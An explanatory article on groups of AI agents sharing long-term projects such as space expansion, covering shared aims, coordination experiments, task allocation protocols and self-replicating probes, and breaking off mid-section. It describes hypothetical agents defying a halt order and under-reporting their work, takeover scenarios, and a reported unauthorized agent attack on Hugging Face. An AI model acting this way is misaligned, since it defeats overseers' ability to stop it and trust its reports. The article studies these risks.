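# AI systems that cooperate among themselves on a long-term project such as space expansion

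## What does it mean for AI systems to share a long-term project?

AI systems share a long-term project when several of them work towards one distant outcome, each takes the others' work into account, and the effort continues after any one system stops running. The subject belongs mainly to AI safety, which studies how to keep AI systems from doing harm, and to the younger field of cooperative AI, which studies how AI systems and people can solve problems of cooperation. A common example is the settlement or industrial use of space. Nobody has documented a group of AI systems taking up such a project on its own initiative, but companies already use hundreds or thousands of AI systems on a single task. Those systems write to one another, divide the work and sometimes depart from their instructions.

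### Agents, instances and principals

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and takes actions, often over many steps, to reach a goal. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025), a survey by more than forty researchers, tends to reserve the term for more autonomous and goal-directed systems, but acknowledges that it is not always clear which systems qualify. An agent's principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it is supposed to act.

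Most agents in the current debate run on large language models, which on their own only produce text. Developers turn a model into an agent by adding software that carries out any commands in that text, such as running a program, opening a file or searching the web, and adds the results to what the model reads next. This cycle repeats until the task ends or the budget runs out. Each running copy of the model is called an instance. Copying software costs little, so a developer can spread the expense of training over millions of instances, as Hammond and colleagues point out. Instances of one model start with the same trained tendencies, but they come to know different things about the job because each reads only what comes up in its own run.

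That gap is why agents need to communicate. To send a message, an agent issues a command, and the software adds the message to the text that another agent reads. Files are slower but last longer. An agent can save a plan or code in shared storage, and another can open it hours later, perhaps after the first has shut down. Files also help because every language model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can take in at once. A long job produces more text than the window can hold, and the agents that continue the job lose whatever nobody wrote down.

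Until recently, AI models cooperated badly. In interviews recounted by the newsletter Understanding AI, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown explained that developers had trained earlier models to reason alone, and that incoming messages disrupted their work. OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents, gives them messaging tools and encourages them to achieve goals together. In September 2026, the company announced that 10,000 agents had jointly solved a famous mathematical problem within days.

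AI systems that share a long-term project are an AI collective, a set of agents that exchange information and act together, whether or not anyone planned it. Journalists usually say "swarm". *What is an "AI swarm"*, from CBS News, defines that term more narrowly as a group of AIs working together towards a shared goal.

### Sharing an aim

An agent has an aim if its choices keep tending towards some outcome, even when circumstances change. Having an aim in this sense does not imply experience or desire. Agents share an aim when they each work towards the same outcome and know that the others do too.

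AI systems can have similar aims without sharing a project. Suppose two mining agents on the Moon each try to secure the same ice deposit for their own operator, so that only one can succeed. They would share an aim if both were working to get the deposit mined, regardless of which agent mined it. Hammond and colleagues call the first kind of preferences symmetric and the second kind identical. They note that two people rarely have identical preferences, but a developer can give any number of AI agents the same goal.

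Agents that share a goal can still get in each other's way. The same researchers trained two copies of an older model, GPT-3.5, to follow different driving customs. One learned to pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, the other to the left. Both aimed to clear the road, but they failed in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, while copies without this training failed in two. The two drivers could not agree on a convention beforehand, and the researchers expect better communication to remove much of the problem. It may persist in a project where agents from different decades and manufacturers must meet and work together.

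Four words describe what agents do together, and ordinary usage blurs them:

- Coordination is fitting one's actions to those of others so that they do not clash, as when two cargo craft take different landing slots.
- Cooperation is acting together so that the participants do better by their aims than they would alone, as when one agent supplies power and another supplies metal.
- Collusion is cooperation that is unwanted because it harms outsiders or breaks the rules under which the agents act, though authors disagree about where it begins.
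- A coalition is a group of agents, possibly with different aims, that agree to act jointly towards outsiders.

### Four origins of one project

A fleet of several thousand AI agents on the Moon might run excavators and furnaces, put up solar panels, and after some years send machines on to the asteroids. This activity would look the same through a telescope in all of the following cases, which differ in where the aim came from and who can end the project.

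In the simplest case, people assign the project. A space agency sets the goal, the budget and the conditions for stopping, and the agents share an aim because the agency gave it to all of them. Hammond and colleagues think this is perhaps the most likely way for agents with a common interest to arise in practice. They give engineering reasons for using many agents: parts of the job must happen in separate places at once, one agent could not manage the whole job, and the others can continue if one fails. The main dangers in an assigned project are confusion among the agents and, over decades, goal drift, a gradual change in what the agents or their successors pursue.

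AI systems can also expand because doing so helps with tasks that people assigned for other reasons. For example, one agent might have to supply computing power, another to make rocket fuel cheaply, and a third to keep a communications network running for a century. More energy and material would help each of them, so they jointly build a larger plant than anyone ordered. Expansion is a means to their tasks, and in principle they would drop it if their principals withdrew those tasks. Whether they have overstepped depends on what their instructions allowed. Each principal might approve of its own agent's share of the expansion but still object to the total.

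The agents may instead serve rival principals. For example, a company might send a fleet to sell metal and a university might send one to build a telescope, and both would gain from a common launch system. They can agree to build it without either adopting the other's aim. But as Hammond and colleagues observe, agents that serve their principals well can still come into conflict if the principals' interests diverge. An agreed project therefore depends on commitment, a promise or constraint that others have reason to believe will hold later.

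Finally, agents may pursue the project against their principals' wishes. For example, they might keep the furnaces running after the agency orders a halt, or under-report how much they have built. This description fits only if the agents are acting on an aim that their principals reject and had enough information to recognise the objection. It does not fit a fleet that was out of contact and never received the order. Most scenarios in which AI systems take power from people start from a project of this kind.

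A project can pass from one of these cases to another without any visible change in the work. An assigned project becomes a defiant one when the agents ignore an order to stop. Two companies may see an agreement between their fleets as cooperation, while their customers see it as collusion. To tell which case applies, an observer has to examine the agents' instructions, their messages and their response to being told to stop.

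There is much more evidence for some of these cases than for others. AI systems routinely work together on assigned tasks, and the mathematical problem of September 2026 is a large example. Agents have also formed groups that nobody authorized, though with short-term aims. According to CBS News, about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages in July 2026, and some 700 of them took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Only theoretical arguments and scenarios cover projects that agents choose themselves and sustain over years.

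### Why space expansion is the usual example

Expanding into space would take far longer than any single agent runs, so the aim has to survive in files, hardware and successor systems. Voyager 1, which left Earth in 1977, has covered less than a thousandth of the distance to the nearest star. The work also needs many agents, because the sites are far apart and each requires decisions on the spot. Some proposals would add agents through self-replicating probes, spacecraft that build copies of themselves from material they find where they arrive.

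Agents with little else in common could plausibly share a project of space expansion because it offers resources that most of them could use. Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's light, and an agent could use more energy whether it aims to prove theorems, make steel or protect a city. Researchers use the term instrumental convergence for this pattern, in which agents with very different aims have reason to seek some of the same means. An agent whose job is to finish one report by Friday gains nothing from an asteroid, so the argument applies only to aims that are open-ended, or large enough for the extra resources to justify a long wait.

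Distance also weakens supervision. A radio signal takes a little over a second to reach the Moon, about 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, and more than four years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun. Nobody on Earth could approve each step of the work, and an order to stop would arrive late.

The example is misleading in one respect, because the early stages of any space project depend on launch pads, chip factories and spare parts on Earth, all of which people control and can watch. People could cut off supplies to a fleet on the Moon more easily than to a group of agents spread across ordinary data centres. The difficulties of distance only take full effect once the machines can maintain and replace themselves.

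### How long agents can work alone

The best-known measure is the 50% time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) defines it as the time a person needs to complete software tasks that an AI has a 50% chance of solving. A five-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person five hours, though the AI may finish them much faster or slower. METR published an update on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a second-hand account based on reporting by The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

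Clock time is a separate matter. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated company network in all 12 attempts, and the median run took about 15 hours, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

Estimates from everyday work are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed on their own 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. Both October rates are below one half, on tasks much shorter than the working week on METR's scale. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam applies a stricter standard of 80% success. He estimates that agents meet it on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting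 the company's data in the agents' favour, and nine minutes at Google. He argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks with a mechanical test of success, while real assignments are often messy and hard to test. METR's own update is consistent with this. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff asked models to design new evaluations and found none of the results useful, although the newest models came closer than those of a year before.

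The trend may not extend to a project in space, because its doublings are not equally difficult. Ten years of one person's labour is about 20,000 hours, or 500 working weeks of 40 hours. Going from one week to 500 is about nine doublings, which at 3.6 months each would take less than three years. But Fithian recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems and found that going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are a tenfold increase. There are also no measurements of horizons near ten years.

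Adding more agents only partly substitutes for giving them more time. Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher quoted in Understanding AI, uses a parameter from economics, λ, to describe how well a task divides among workers. In the usual form of that model, N agents do N^λ times as much work as one agent in the same time. Ord estimates that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for groups of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, so 100 agents would do about 10 to 25 times as much work as one.

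More depends on whether the agents can tell when a stage has failed. Suppose a project has ten week-long stages, each with an even chance of success. If nobody checks the results, all ten stages will succeed in about one project in a thousand. If the agents can recognise a failed stage and repeat it, they will finish in about 20 weeks on average. Consistent with this, a study by Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley found that teams of agents helped most on long tasks whose progress someone could check along the way. Agents could check for themselves whether a furnace on the Moon produces metal. But deciding whether the settlement should have had a furnace at all takes the kind of judgment they were weak at in the November tests.

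## How can a group of AI agents come to hold a common aim?

AI agents can come to hold a common aim because they receive the same instruction, had the same training, or have different goals that require the same means. They can also pass an aim to one another through messages, or negotiate a compromise when they disagree. A group may combine several of these routes. The routes differ in where the aim is stored, and therefore in who can change it.

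### Five routes

The simplest way to give a group of agents a common aim is to give them all the same instruction. Software places a text such as "keep the lunar furnaces supplied with ore" at the start of what every instance reads, and each instance chooses actions that fit it. No agent has to persuade another. The aim lasts as long as the text stays in the context window or in a file that the agents consult, and whoever controls the text can replace it. The instruction has to name a common outcome, because "keep your furnace supplied" would give each agent a separate goal.

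AI agents can come to share an aim through common training, without written instructions that state it. Developers adjust a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to what it reads, to make the behaviour they reward more likely, and every instance of the model runs on the same weights. Suppose training had rewarded a model so heavily for finishing construction jobs that it kept building when nobody had asked it to. All its copies would share that tendency, wherever they were, and rewriting their prompts might not remove it.

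Instrumental convergence gives agents with different final goals a reason to seek the same means, but this produces a joint effort only where they can share those means or make more of them together. Everyone who needs a communications relay has a reason to help build it, because serving one more user takes few extra resources. A tonne of ice that one agent melts, however, is no longer available to the others.

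An aim can spread through messages because a language model reads them in the same context window as its instructions. The model may adopt a goal that another agent proposes, then pass it on or save it in a file that others will open. The aim keeps spreading only if each adopter brings in more than one new agent on average. Suppose each adopter writes to five agents that have not yet heard of the aim. If one in four adopts it, each adopter brings in 1.25 others on average, and after 20 steps the newest group of adopters is about 87 times as large as the first. If only one in six adopts it, the average falls below one and the aim dies out.

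Finally, agents with different aims can negotiate a compromise and all work towards what they agreed.

### Conventions that nobody planned

Language-model agents have settled on a shared choice without being told to, though the choice was only a letter of the alphabet. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, usually worked with groups of 24 agents, all instances of one model. At each step, their software picked two agents at random, and each chose one of ten letters without seeing the other's choice. Both agents gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see a record of its own last five games. The prompt described a game between two players and did not mention a wider group.

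The researchers tested three versions of Meta's Llama and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With each of the four models, groups came to use a single letter, and all but the oldest Llama did so within about 15 rounds of play across the group. In further tests with one Llama model, groups of 200 agents agreed about as fast, and agents also reached agreement when they could choose from all 26 letters. In a two-letter version, Llama 3.1 agents repeated a letter that had just matched 99% of the time and switched after a mismatch 97% of the time. This habit leads to agreement because, as a letter becomes more common, agents that play anything else mismatch more often and switch to it.

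The groups also developed preferences that their members did not show when tested alone. Llama 3.1 agents that had not yet played any games chose M over Q 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance, yet all 40 groups settled on M. The bias came from how agents reacted to experience. After failing with M and then with Q, an agent went back to M in 85% of cases, but after failing with Q and then with M, it went back to Q in only 45%. A safety test on single agents with empty memories would not have detected this bias.

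Once a group had settled on one letter, the researchers added agents that always played the other. In a Llama 3 group of 48, one such agent was enough to overturn the less favoured letter, but it took six to overturn the favoured one. Claude groups needed five out of 24 in either case, close to the 25% threshold in an earlier experiment with people. Llama 2 groups gave up their favoured letter only when 16 of the 24 agents, a two-thirds majority, were committed to the other. The thresholds come from ten runs per experiment, and from only three for Llama 3.

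Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, dispute that these conventions arose spontaneously. They point out that the simulation's code narrows an agent's options to the last letter that matched, which makes repetition trivial. They also suspect that the models' training data described such games and that the models were reproducing the known result. When they showed the rules to 14 models, most identified a coordination game and gave repeating a success as the best move, though fewer predicted that everyone would converge.

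In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answer that if agents had stuck with the first letter they matched on, the group would have stayed divided, because different pairs match on different letters. They add that a model following a script would not have given way to a committed minority. This is a good answer to the charge that the models were reproducing an outcome they already knew, but the researchers accept that the habit of repeating a success may have come partly from training. If so, the agents converged partly because they had all learned the same habit.

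A shared convention is still much weaker than a shared aim. In their reply, Flint Ashery and colleagues define a convention as the outcome everyone expects where two or more actions would do equally well. Drivers who all keep to the right may be heading for different towns, and each would switch to the left if everyone else did. An agent with an aim looks for another way when one fails, and may carry on after others have given up. None of the agents in the naming game was trying to get the group to agree. Flint Ashery and colleagues later gave several models the rules and asked whether they faced one player or a population, and every answer was one player. The thresholds for committed minorities also do not carry over to aims, because an agent loses nothing by changing from Q to M once its partners have changed, whereas a new aim may conflict with its instructions.

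### Training and instruction at OpenAI

In podcast remarks collected by Understanding AI, Noam Brown says little about how OpenAI trains its agents to work as a team. In June 2025 he compared the AI systems of the day to cavemen, because they worked in isolation and had nothing like a civilisation. He thought earlier attempts at cooperation had relied too much on hand-holding. OpenAI's presentations that year still showed agents in a fixed hierarchy, but its current agents devise a structure to suit the task. Brown called this behaviour "a very difficult thing to train" and credited the eventual success mainly to more general and powerful models.

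He does not say how OpenAI distributes the reward in training, which could matter a great deal. If every agent receives the group's score, agents are rewarded for helping one another, but if each is scored on its own part, they may learn to help only when they gain by it. In either case, the models learn a readiness to work with others, which could serve almost any goal. *Understanding AI* raises the worry that outsiders on the internet might trick such agents into working against their users, or that the agents might talk one another into goals that no user wanted.

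People set the goal for the mathematical project of September 2026. The Navier–Stokes problem is to determine whether the equations for fluid flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit from a smooth start. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company divided its agents into groups whose members could write to one another. Some groups received versions of the problem that called for a proof that the flow always stays smooth, and others received versions that called for a disproof. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. Staff then moved agents from other problems, showed them that solution, and used OpenAI's coding agent Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the rest.

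A group of about 10,000 agents found the disproof around 88 hours after the first agents started, and the work took 2.7 million messages. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. According to Understanding AI, Brown said that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well, and he gave the multi-agent approach less than 10% of the credit.

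During the run, OpenAI also replaced the model with a version that had trained for longer. Work on the problem continued because the goal was in the prompts, where new instances could read it. A project that outlasts many generations of hardware could keep its aim in the same way, as long as the agents in each generation read the text and take it to mean the same thing.

### Acting together

People can do the same thing at the same time without doing it together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* recounts an example by the philosopher John Searle, in which people in a park run to a shelter when it starts to rain, and on another day dancers make the same movements as part of a performance. Only the dancers act together, and Searle attributes the difference to their intentions. He also imagines business graduates who have read Adam Smith and believe humanity gains most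 if everyone pursues their own profit. Each pursues profit partly for humanity's sake and knows the others do too, yet they are not working together. AI agents that each expand their own power supply, knowing the rest are doing the same, are in a similar position.

Michael Bratman, a philosopher at Stanford, has proposed conditions that are together sufficient for two agents to share an intention. Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science, an online philosophy course, quotes them in full. In simpler words:

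- Each intends that the two of them do the thing together.
- Each intends that they do it because of both their intentions, and by way of sub-plans that mesh.
- Both of these facts are common knowledge: each knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on.

Sub-plans mesh if the agents can carry them all out. If two people mean to paint a house together, but one plans to paint it all green and the other all purple, they do not yet share an intention to paint it. Bratman requires each participant to intend to make the plans fit, but they need not fit from the start, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Shared Agency* point out. The participants may have different reasons, as rival parties do when they pass a law together. Two fleets of AI agents that serve rival principals could therefore share an intention to build a launch system.

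An AI agent that can keep a plan and revise it could meet most of these conditions. Bratman (2022) argues in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* that the capacity to organise one's own activities over time, with a few additions, is enough for acting together on a small scale. But in *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention*, Bratman (2008) limits the theory to small groups in which nobody has authority over the rest, such as a duet but not an orchestra with a conductor. OpenAI's 10,000 agents, which staff redirected as they worked, were more like the orchestra.

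Bratman's conditions also leave it unclear who may withdraw. *Shared intention and personal intentions*, by the philosopher Margaret Gilbert, gives a rival account in which people share an intention when they are jointly committed to intend something as a body. She holds that nobody can cancel that commitment alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, some find this too strong.

Computer scientists have looked more closely at how joint work should end. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, consider two drivers, A and B. A has agreed to lead B until B knows the way home. If each has only a private intention to do his part, A may realise that he does not know the way either and simply speed off. Or B may pull over with engine trouble, and A may conclude that B knows the way now and drive on. To prevent this, the researchers define a joint persistent goal. Two agents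 have one for an outcome p when:

- They mutually believe that p is not yet true.
- They mutually believe that each wants p to come about.
- They go on mutually believing that each has p at least as a "weak goal", until they mutually believe that p is achieved, that it is impossible, or that their reason for wanting it no longer holds.

In the researchers' logic, agent x has a weak goal towards y if one of three things is true:

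WG(x, y, p) = [¬B(p) ∧ G(◇p)] ∨ [B(p) ∧ G(◇MB(p))] ∨ [B(□¬p) ∧ G(◇MB(□¬p))]

B means that x believes something, G that x has it as a goal, and MB that x and y mutually believe it. The symbol ◇ means "at some point" and □¬p means "p will never be true". In the first case, x is still pursuing p. In the second and third, x believes that p has been achieved or that it is impossible, and now has the goal of making that known to y. The computer scientist Peter Stone includes a fourth case in lecture slides on teamwork, in which x has decided that p is irrelevant and wants the team to know.

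The definition requires agents to communicate. An excavator that finds its ore body exhausted may stop digging, but it must tell the haulers, so they can rely on hearing from it and don't need to keep checking. Levesque and colleagues assume that agents can always deliver such messages. For cases where they might not be able to, they suggest an expiry date, after which the commitment ends regardless of the goal's status.

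### Do copies of one model share an aim?

Identical copies look like the easiest case. Levesque and colleagues even prove that if the two agents are the same, a joint persistent goal is just an ordinary individual goal. But their theorem concerns one agent with one set of beliefs, which knows its own mind automatically. Two instances of a model can know different things, so a message has to do the work that introspection does within a single agent. How copies fare on the two tests depends on what they have read and what they can tell one another:

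| Situation of the copies | Bratman's shared intention | Joint persistent goal |
|---|---|---|
| Same task, unaware of one another | Fail: none intends to act with the others | Fail: no mutual belief |
| Same joint task, known to all, but no messages | Can pass if each plans around the others | Breaks down when one makes a discovery it cannot report |
| Same joint task with messages, but each stops silently when it thinks the task is over | Can pass while they work | Fail: none sets out to tell the others |
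| Same joint task with messages, and each reports success or failure | Can pass | Can pass |
| Each works only for its own user or score | Fail, unless they also agree on something to do together | Fail, with the same exception |

Copies of an AI system that cannot exchange messages have one advantage over strangers, because each can guess how the others will reason. But their similarity can also lead them to duplicate work. If 50 copies read the same survey and all conclude that the northern crater needs an excavator most, all 50 will drive there. Giving each copy a number and a rule that assigns craters by number would prevent this.

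A conflict of aims is harder to fix. Suppose two copies of a model share a power plant that produces 100 kilowatts, and each is instructed to do as much computing as possible for "my user". The copies have the same weights and the same instruction, word for word, but "my user" refers to a different person for each, so each would aim to get all 100 kilowatts. Training can cause the same conflict. If it teaches a model to maximise "my score", each copy will value its own score.

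Something like this happened in the naming game, where Flint Ashery and colleagues report that agents that aimed to maximise their own points often treated their partner as an opponent. Some accepted a loss to reduce the partner's total, even though the partner was a copy of the same model. The researchers do not say how often this happened, and the models date from 2023 and 2024.

OpenAI's newer agents sometimes did the opposite. In the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, some made sacrifices for the group, according to Understanding AI. But OpenAI had by then begun to train models for teamwork, so these agents are poor evidence that likeness alone produces a common aim. A more direct test would offer one copy a choice between 10 points for itself and 20 for another copy. A copy that cares about the total rather than its own score would give the points away. Testers would have to vary the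 wording and the stakes, since a model might recognise the puzzle and give the answer it had learned.

### When the group decides against its members

A group can also pursue an aim that many of its members do not hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a graduate student whose rocket research the United States funds to win the space race. The student does useful work but cares only about a career and a mortgage. Similarly, an agent that smelts aluminium for a lunar settlement might have no goal beyond running its furnace. To find out such a group's aim, an observer has to look at how the group makes decisions.

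The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in their book *Group Agency* (2011) that a group can be an agent in its own right if it forms judgements and goals, acts on them, and keeps them reasonably consistent. Majority voting does not guarantee consistency. Suppose three agents must decide on a launch, and all accept that it should go ahead if, and only if, there is enough ore and the route is safe:

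| | Enough ore? | Safe route? | Launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Agent 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The group's votes are inconsistent even though each agent's are consistent. The group votes that there is enough ore, that the route is safe, and that these two facts would justify a launch, but it also votes against launching. If it acts on all of these votes, it may load the ore and clear the route without launching the rocket.

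To stay consistent, the group has to stop deciding every question by a separate majority vote. It can vote on the ore and the route and let those results decide the launch, in which case the rocket leaves. It can vote only on the launch and take no view of the reasons, in which case the rocket stays, but the group has no judgement about ore to guide its next purchase. Or it can treat earlier decisions as binding, which gives power to whoever sets the order of the votes. For example, if the group approves the ore and then rejects the launch, it must declare the route unsafe, even though two of its three members think it is safe.

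Replacing majority rule with a more sophisticated rule does not remove the difficulty. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that, for connected questions like these, no voting rule can accept any consistent views the members may have, give every member equal weight, settle each question in the same way from the votes on that question alone, and always produce a complete and consistent set of answers. A group that wants to act as one agent must relax one of these requirements, and its decisions can then differ from its members' opinions. Someone who asked the three agents separately whether to launch would hear two say no, and might wrongly predict that the group would not launch.

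Instances of one model with the same information would usually vote alike, so the problem would rarely arise. They are more likely to split when they have read different things. Agent 2 may have seen a radar survey that shows debris on the route, and agent 3 an assay that shows too little ore. If both are right, the launch would fail for two reasons, yet a majority would vote against each finding. The agents could avoid this by sharing the survey and the assay before they vote.

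## How would AI agents organise and sustain a project such as space expansion?

At a single site, AI agents could divide the work with methods that computer scientists have used since the 1970s. If they were spread across many stars, they would have to make most decisions locally, because an answer from even the nearest neighbour would take years. They would also have to keep thousands of generations of machines working towards the same aim, which nobody has tried.

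### Three ways to divide the work

The simplest arrangement is a central coordinator, an agent that keeps the list of tasks, assigns them and collects the results. In a market, agents offer to do a task at a stated cost, and whoever needs it done picks an offer. Agents can also post tasks and results on a shared board that all of them can read, and any agent can claim a task. Hearsay-II, a speech-recognition program from Carnegie Mellon University in the 1970s, used such a board. Its modules posted guesses about sounds, words and phrases, and built on one another's guesses.

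*The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) sets out the classic design for a market among agents. The agent that needs a task done is its manager, and the agent that does it is the contractor. These roles last only as long as the task. A contractor can split its task and hire others for the parts, so one agent may be a contractor and a manager at once.

Suppose three agents, A, B and C, have to build a relay station on the Moon. A is in charge of the job and can assemble the radio itself for 30 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of energy. It needs help with a cable trench and a mast, for which the invented costs are:

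| Task | Cost to B | Cost to C |
|---|---|---|
| Dig the trench | 40 kWh | 70 kWh |
| Raise the mast | 10 kWh | 50 kWh |

The trench contract goes through four steps:

1. Announce: A broadcasts a short description of the task. It adds who may bid (agents that can dig), what a bid must contain (the energy cost) and a deadline.
2. Bid: B offers to dig the trench for 40 kWh and C for 70.
3. Award: A chooses B and sends it the details, such as the route. C receives no rejection, because Smith left such notices out to save messages.
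4. Report: B sends an interim report when the trench is half finished and a final report at the end.

A announces the mast while B is still digging the trench. Only idle agents bid in Smith's system, so C wins with a bid of 50 kWh. Building the station takes 120 kWh and ten messages, six for the trench and four for the mast. The total would have been only 110 kWh if C had dug the trench and B had raised the mast. A missed this plan because it awarded one task at a time. A coordinator that knew how much energy B and C each needed for both tasks could have compared the combinations.

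Suppose B breaks down just after its interim report. When no final report arrives, A announces the remaining half of the trench, but C is still working on the mast. Smith's protocol lets a manager ask for an immediate response, so C replies that it is busy, which means A should try again later. If C had replied that it was ineligible, A would have had to relax its conditions instead. Once the mast is up, C bids 35 kWh for the half-trench and finishes it. The breakdown raises the energy used from 120 to 135 kWh and the number of messages from ten to 15.

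If A broke down, recovery would be harder. B and C could still negotiate over other work, and Smith stresses that no single failure can block the whole system. But nobody would receive their reports on the station or assemble the radio unless another agent knew about the job and took it over.

The three methods differ more in a larger group. The figures below are for 1,000 tasks and 100 agents that could do any of them:

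| Method | Messages | Typical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Central coordinator | About 2,000: one assignment and one report per task | All work stops if the coordinator fails; it may become a bottleneck or rely on old information |
| Market | Up to 103,000: one announcement, 100 bids, one award and one report per task | Bids clog the channel; agents win more work than they can start; separate awards miss cheaper combinations |
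| Shared board | 3,000 entries for tasks, claims and results, but up to 300,000 readings if every agent reads them all | Two agents claim the same task; a broken agent's claim blocks others; one false entry misleads everyone |

The coordinator's low figure depends on the reports also containing enough information about each agent's condition to assign the next task well. Smith reduces the market's traffic by letting a manager restrict who may bid, or skip the bidding when it already knows a suitable agent, and by letting an idle agent advertise itself when most others are busy. Smith also recommends large tasks, because negotiating over small ones can take more effort than doing them. The market has another weakness if the agents serve rival principals, because an agent may then bid for everything and carry out only the contracts that suit it.

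When an agent runs on a language model, every entry it reads takes up part of its limited context window. A large project would probably combine the methods, much as OpenAI's mathematical project combined central direction with messages among the agents.

### What groups of spacecraft do today

NASA has already flown spacecraft that divided work among themselves. Its Distributed Spacecraft Autonomy project tested software on Starling, four small satellites launched in July 2023. The satellites used GPS signals to study the ionosphere, the electrically charged part of the upper atmosphere. People set the goal and wrote the rules for choosing which signals to follow. The satellites then shared their measurements and chose the signals themselves, without waiting for commands from the ground.

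In a second project, CADRE (Cooperative Autonomous Distributed Robotic Exploration), NASA will try something similar on the Moon with three rovers, each about the size of a carry-on bag. It wants to show that a group of robots can collect data together without direct commands from controllers on Earth. The rovers have cameras and a radar that can map below the surface. They will communicate by radio with one another and with a base station on their lander.

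*NASA впервые отправит на Луну три автономных лунохода* (2026), a Russian-language news report from bb.lv, covers NASA's plan to send three autonomous rovers to the Moon. Jean-Pierre de la Croix, who leads the mission, says people will give a single command, such as to explore a certain area, and the rovers will decide when to set off, which way to go and how to get round obstacles. One rover will become the leader and divide the ground among the team. Each will then survey its own part, and the results will go into a common map. Because the surface can reach 114 °C by day, the rovers will work for about 30 minutes at a time, then switch off to cool down and recharge.

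CADRE therefore uses a central coordinator, but the team can replace it. Any of the three rovers can lead, and the leader can change the plan if a teammate runs low on power, according to Infobae's *Cómo son los robots autónomos que enviará la NASA a la Luna* (2026). In tests on Earth, the rovers chose routes, warned one another about obstacles and paused when one needed to recharge.

The rovers had not left Earth by late November 2026. JPL, the NASA laboratory that developed them, gives 2026 as the year of arrival on its website, but Intuitive Machines, whose IM-3 lander will carry them, now aims for March or April 2027, according to Zacks Equity Research's *LUNR Q3 Earnings Call Highlights Growth and 2027 Outlook*. Jspace News' *Intuitive Machines revenue rises to $269 million in Q3* (2026) cites a NASA launch schedule that lists the mission for early 2027. The rovers will run experiments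 on the Moon for about 14 Earth days, the length of the lunar daytime.

People chose CADRE's landing site, instruments and purpose. The rovers will decide only how to cover the ground and will not build anything. A fleet that expanded into space would have to find raw materials, make spare parts and eventually replace itself.

### Probes that build more probes

A self-replicating probe would do all of this at another star. *Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes* (Barlow, 2012) assumes engines that reach about 1% of the speed of light and an AI system that can copy itself with the resources found around most stars. Neither exists yet, but Barlow expects people to develop both within a few hundred years.

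People often picture such a probe as a kind of bacterium, a single machine that moves about and divides. Barlow thinks that engineers starting from present technology would end up with something quite different, a collection of machines in three parts:

- Robots and smaller probes of several types explore the new system and gather metals and other materials.
- A "slow assembler" refines the materials and makes components for a factory.
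- The factory, or group of factories, makes new robots and assemblers, which leave for other stars.

Only the robots, the assembler and some starting supplies make the journey. The robots and assembler build the factory on arrival, perhaps on the moons of an outer planet. The set of machines can copy itself as a whole, although no single machine in it can. Barlow assumes that a travelling probe and its fuel have a mass of about ten million tonnes, a figure from an earlier design by Robert Freitas.

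A probe that carried an AI but no industrial equipment could be far lighter. *Artificial Intelligence Probes for Interstellar Exploration and Colonization* (Hein, 2016) estimates that by the middle of the century, a probe with computing power similar to a human brain's would have a mass of hundreds of tonnes, mostly solar cells and radiators. This estimate excludes parts discarded before arrival, so it is not directly comparable with the figure for a probe that carries industrial equipment, but the two figures suggest that the equipment would weigh much more than the AI. The paper also considers a "hive-mind" probe with several independent agents that may collaborate or compete, in which case work would have to be divided even within a single spacecraft.

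Barlow thinks the AI would need great skill at a narrow range of tasks, rather than human judgement. It would have to work out, for example, what an asteroid contains and whether its robots can move the material to the factory. He suggests that it might be wise to limit the probes' intelligence even if engineers could make them smarter.

### How fast the frontier would move

In Barlow's model, each generation of probes makes one hop, builds a factory and sends out the next generation. If a hop covers *h* light years, the probes travel at speed *v* (as a fraction of the speed of light) and replication takes *T* years, the frontier advances at

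frontier speed = *h* / (*T* + *h*/*v*)

The speed of expansion depends on the length of a generation, which is the time to replicate plus the time to travel. With Barlow's 1,000 years for replication and 1% of light speed, a hop of 10 light years takes 1,000 years, followed by 1,000 years of replication. The frontier therefore moves 10 light years every 2,000 years, or 0.5% of the speed of light. The Milky Way is roughly 100,000 light years across, so crossing it would take 20 million years.

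Barlow himself uses hops of 100 light years, which bring the time down to about 11 million years because the probes stop less often. Other changes have these effects:

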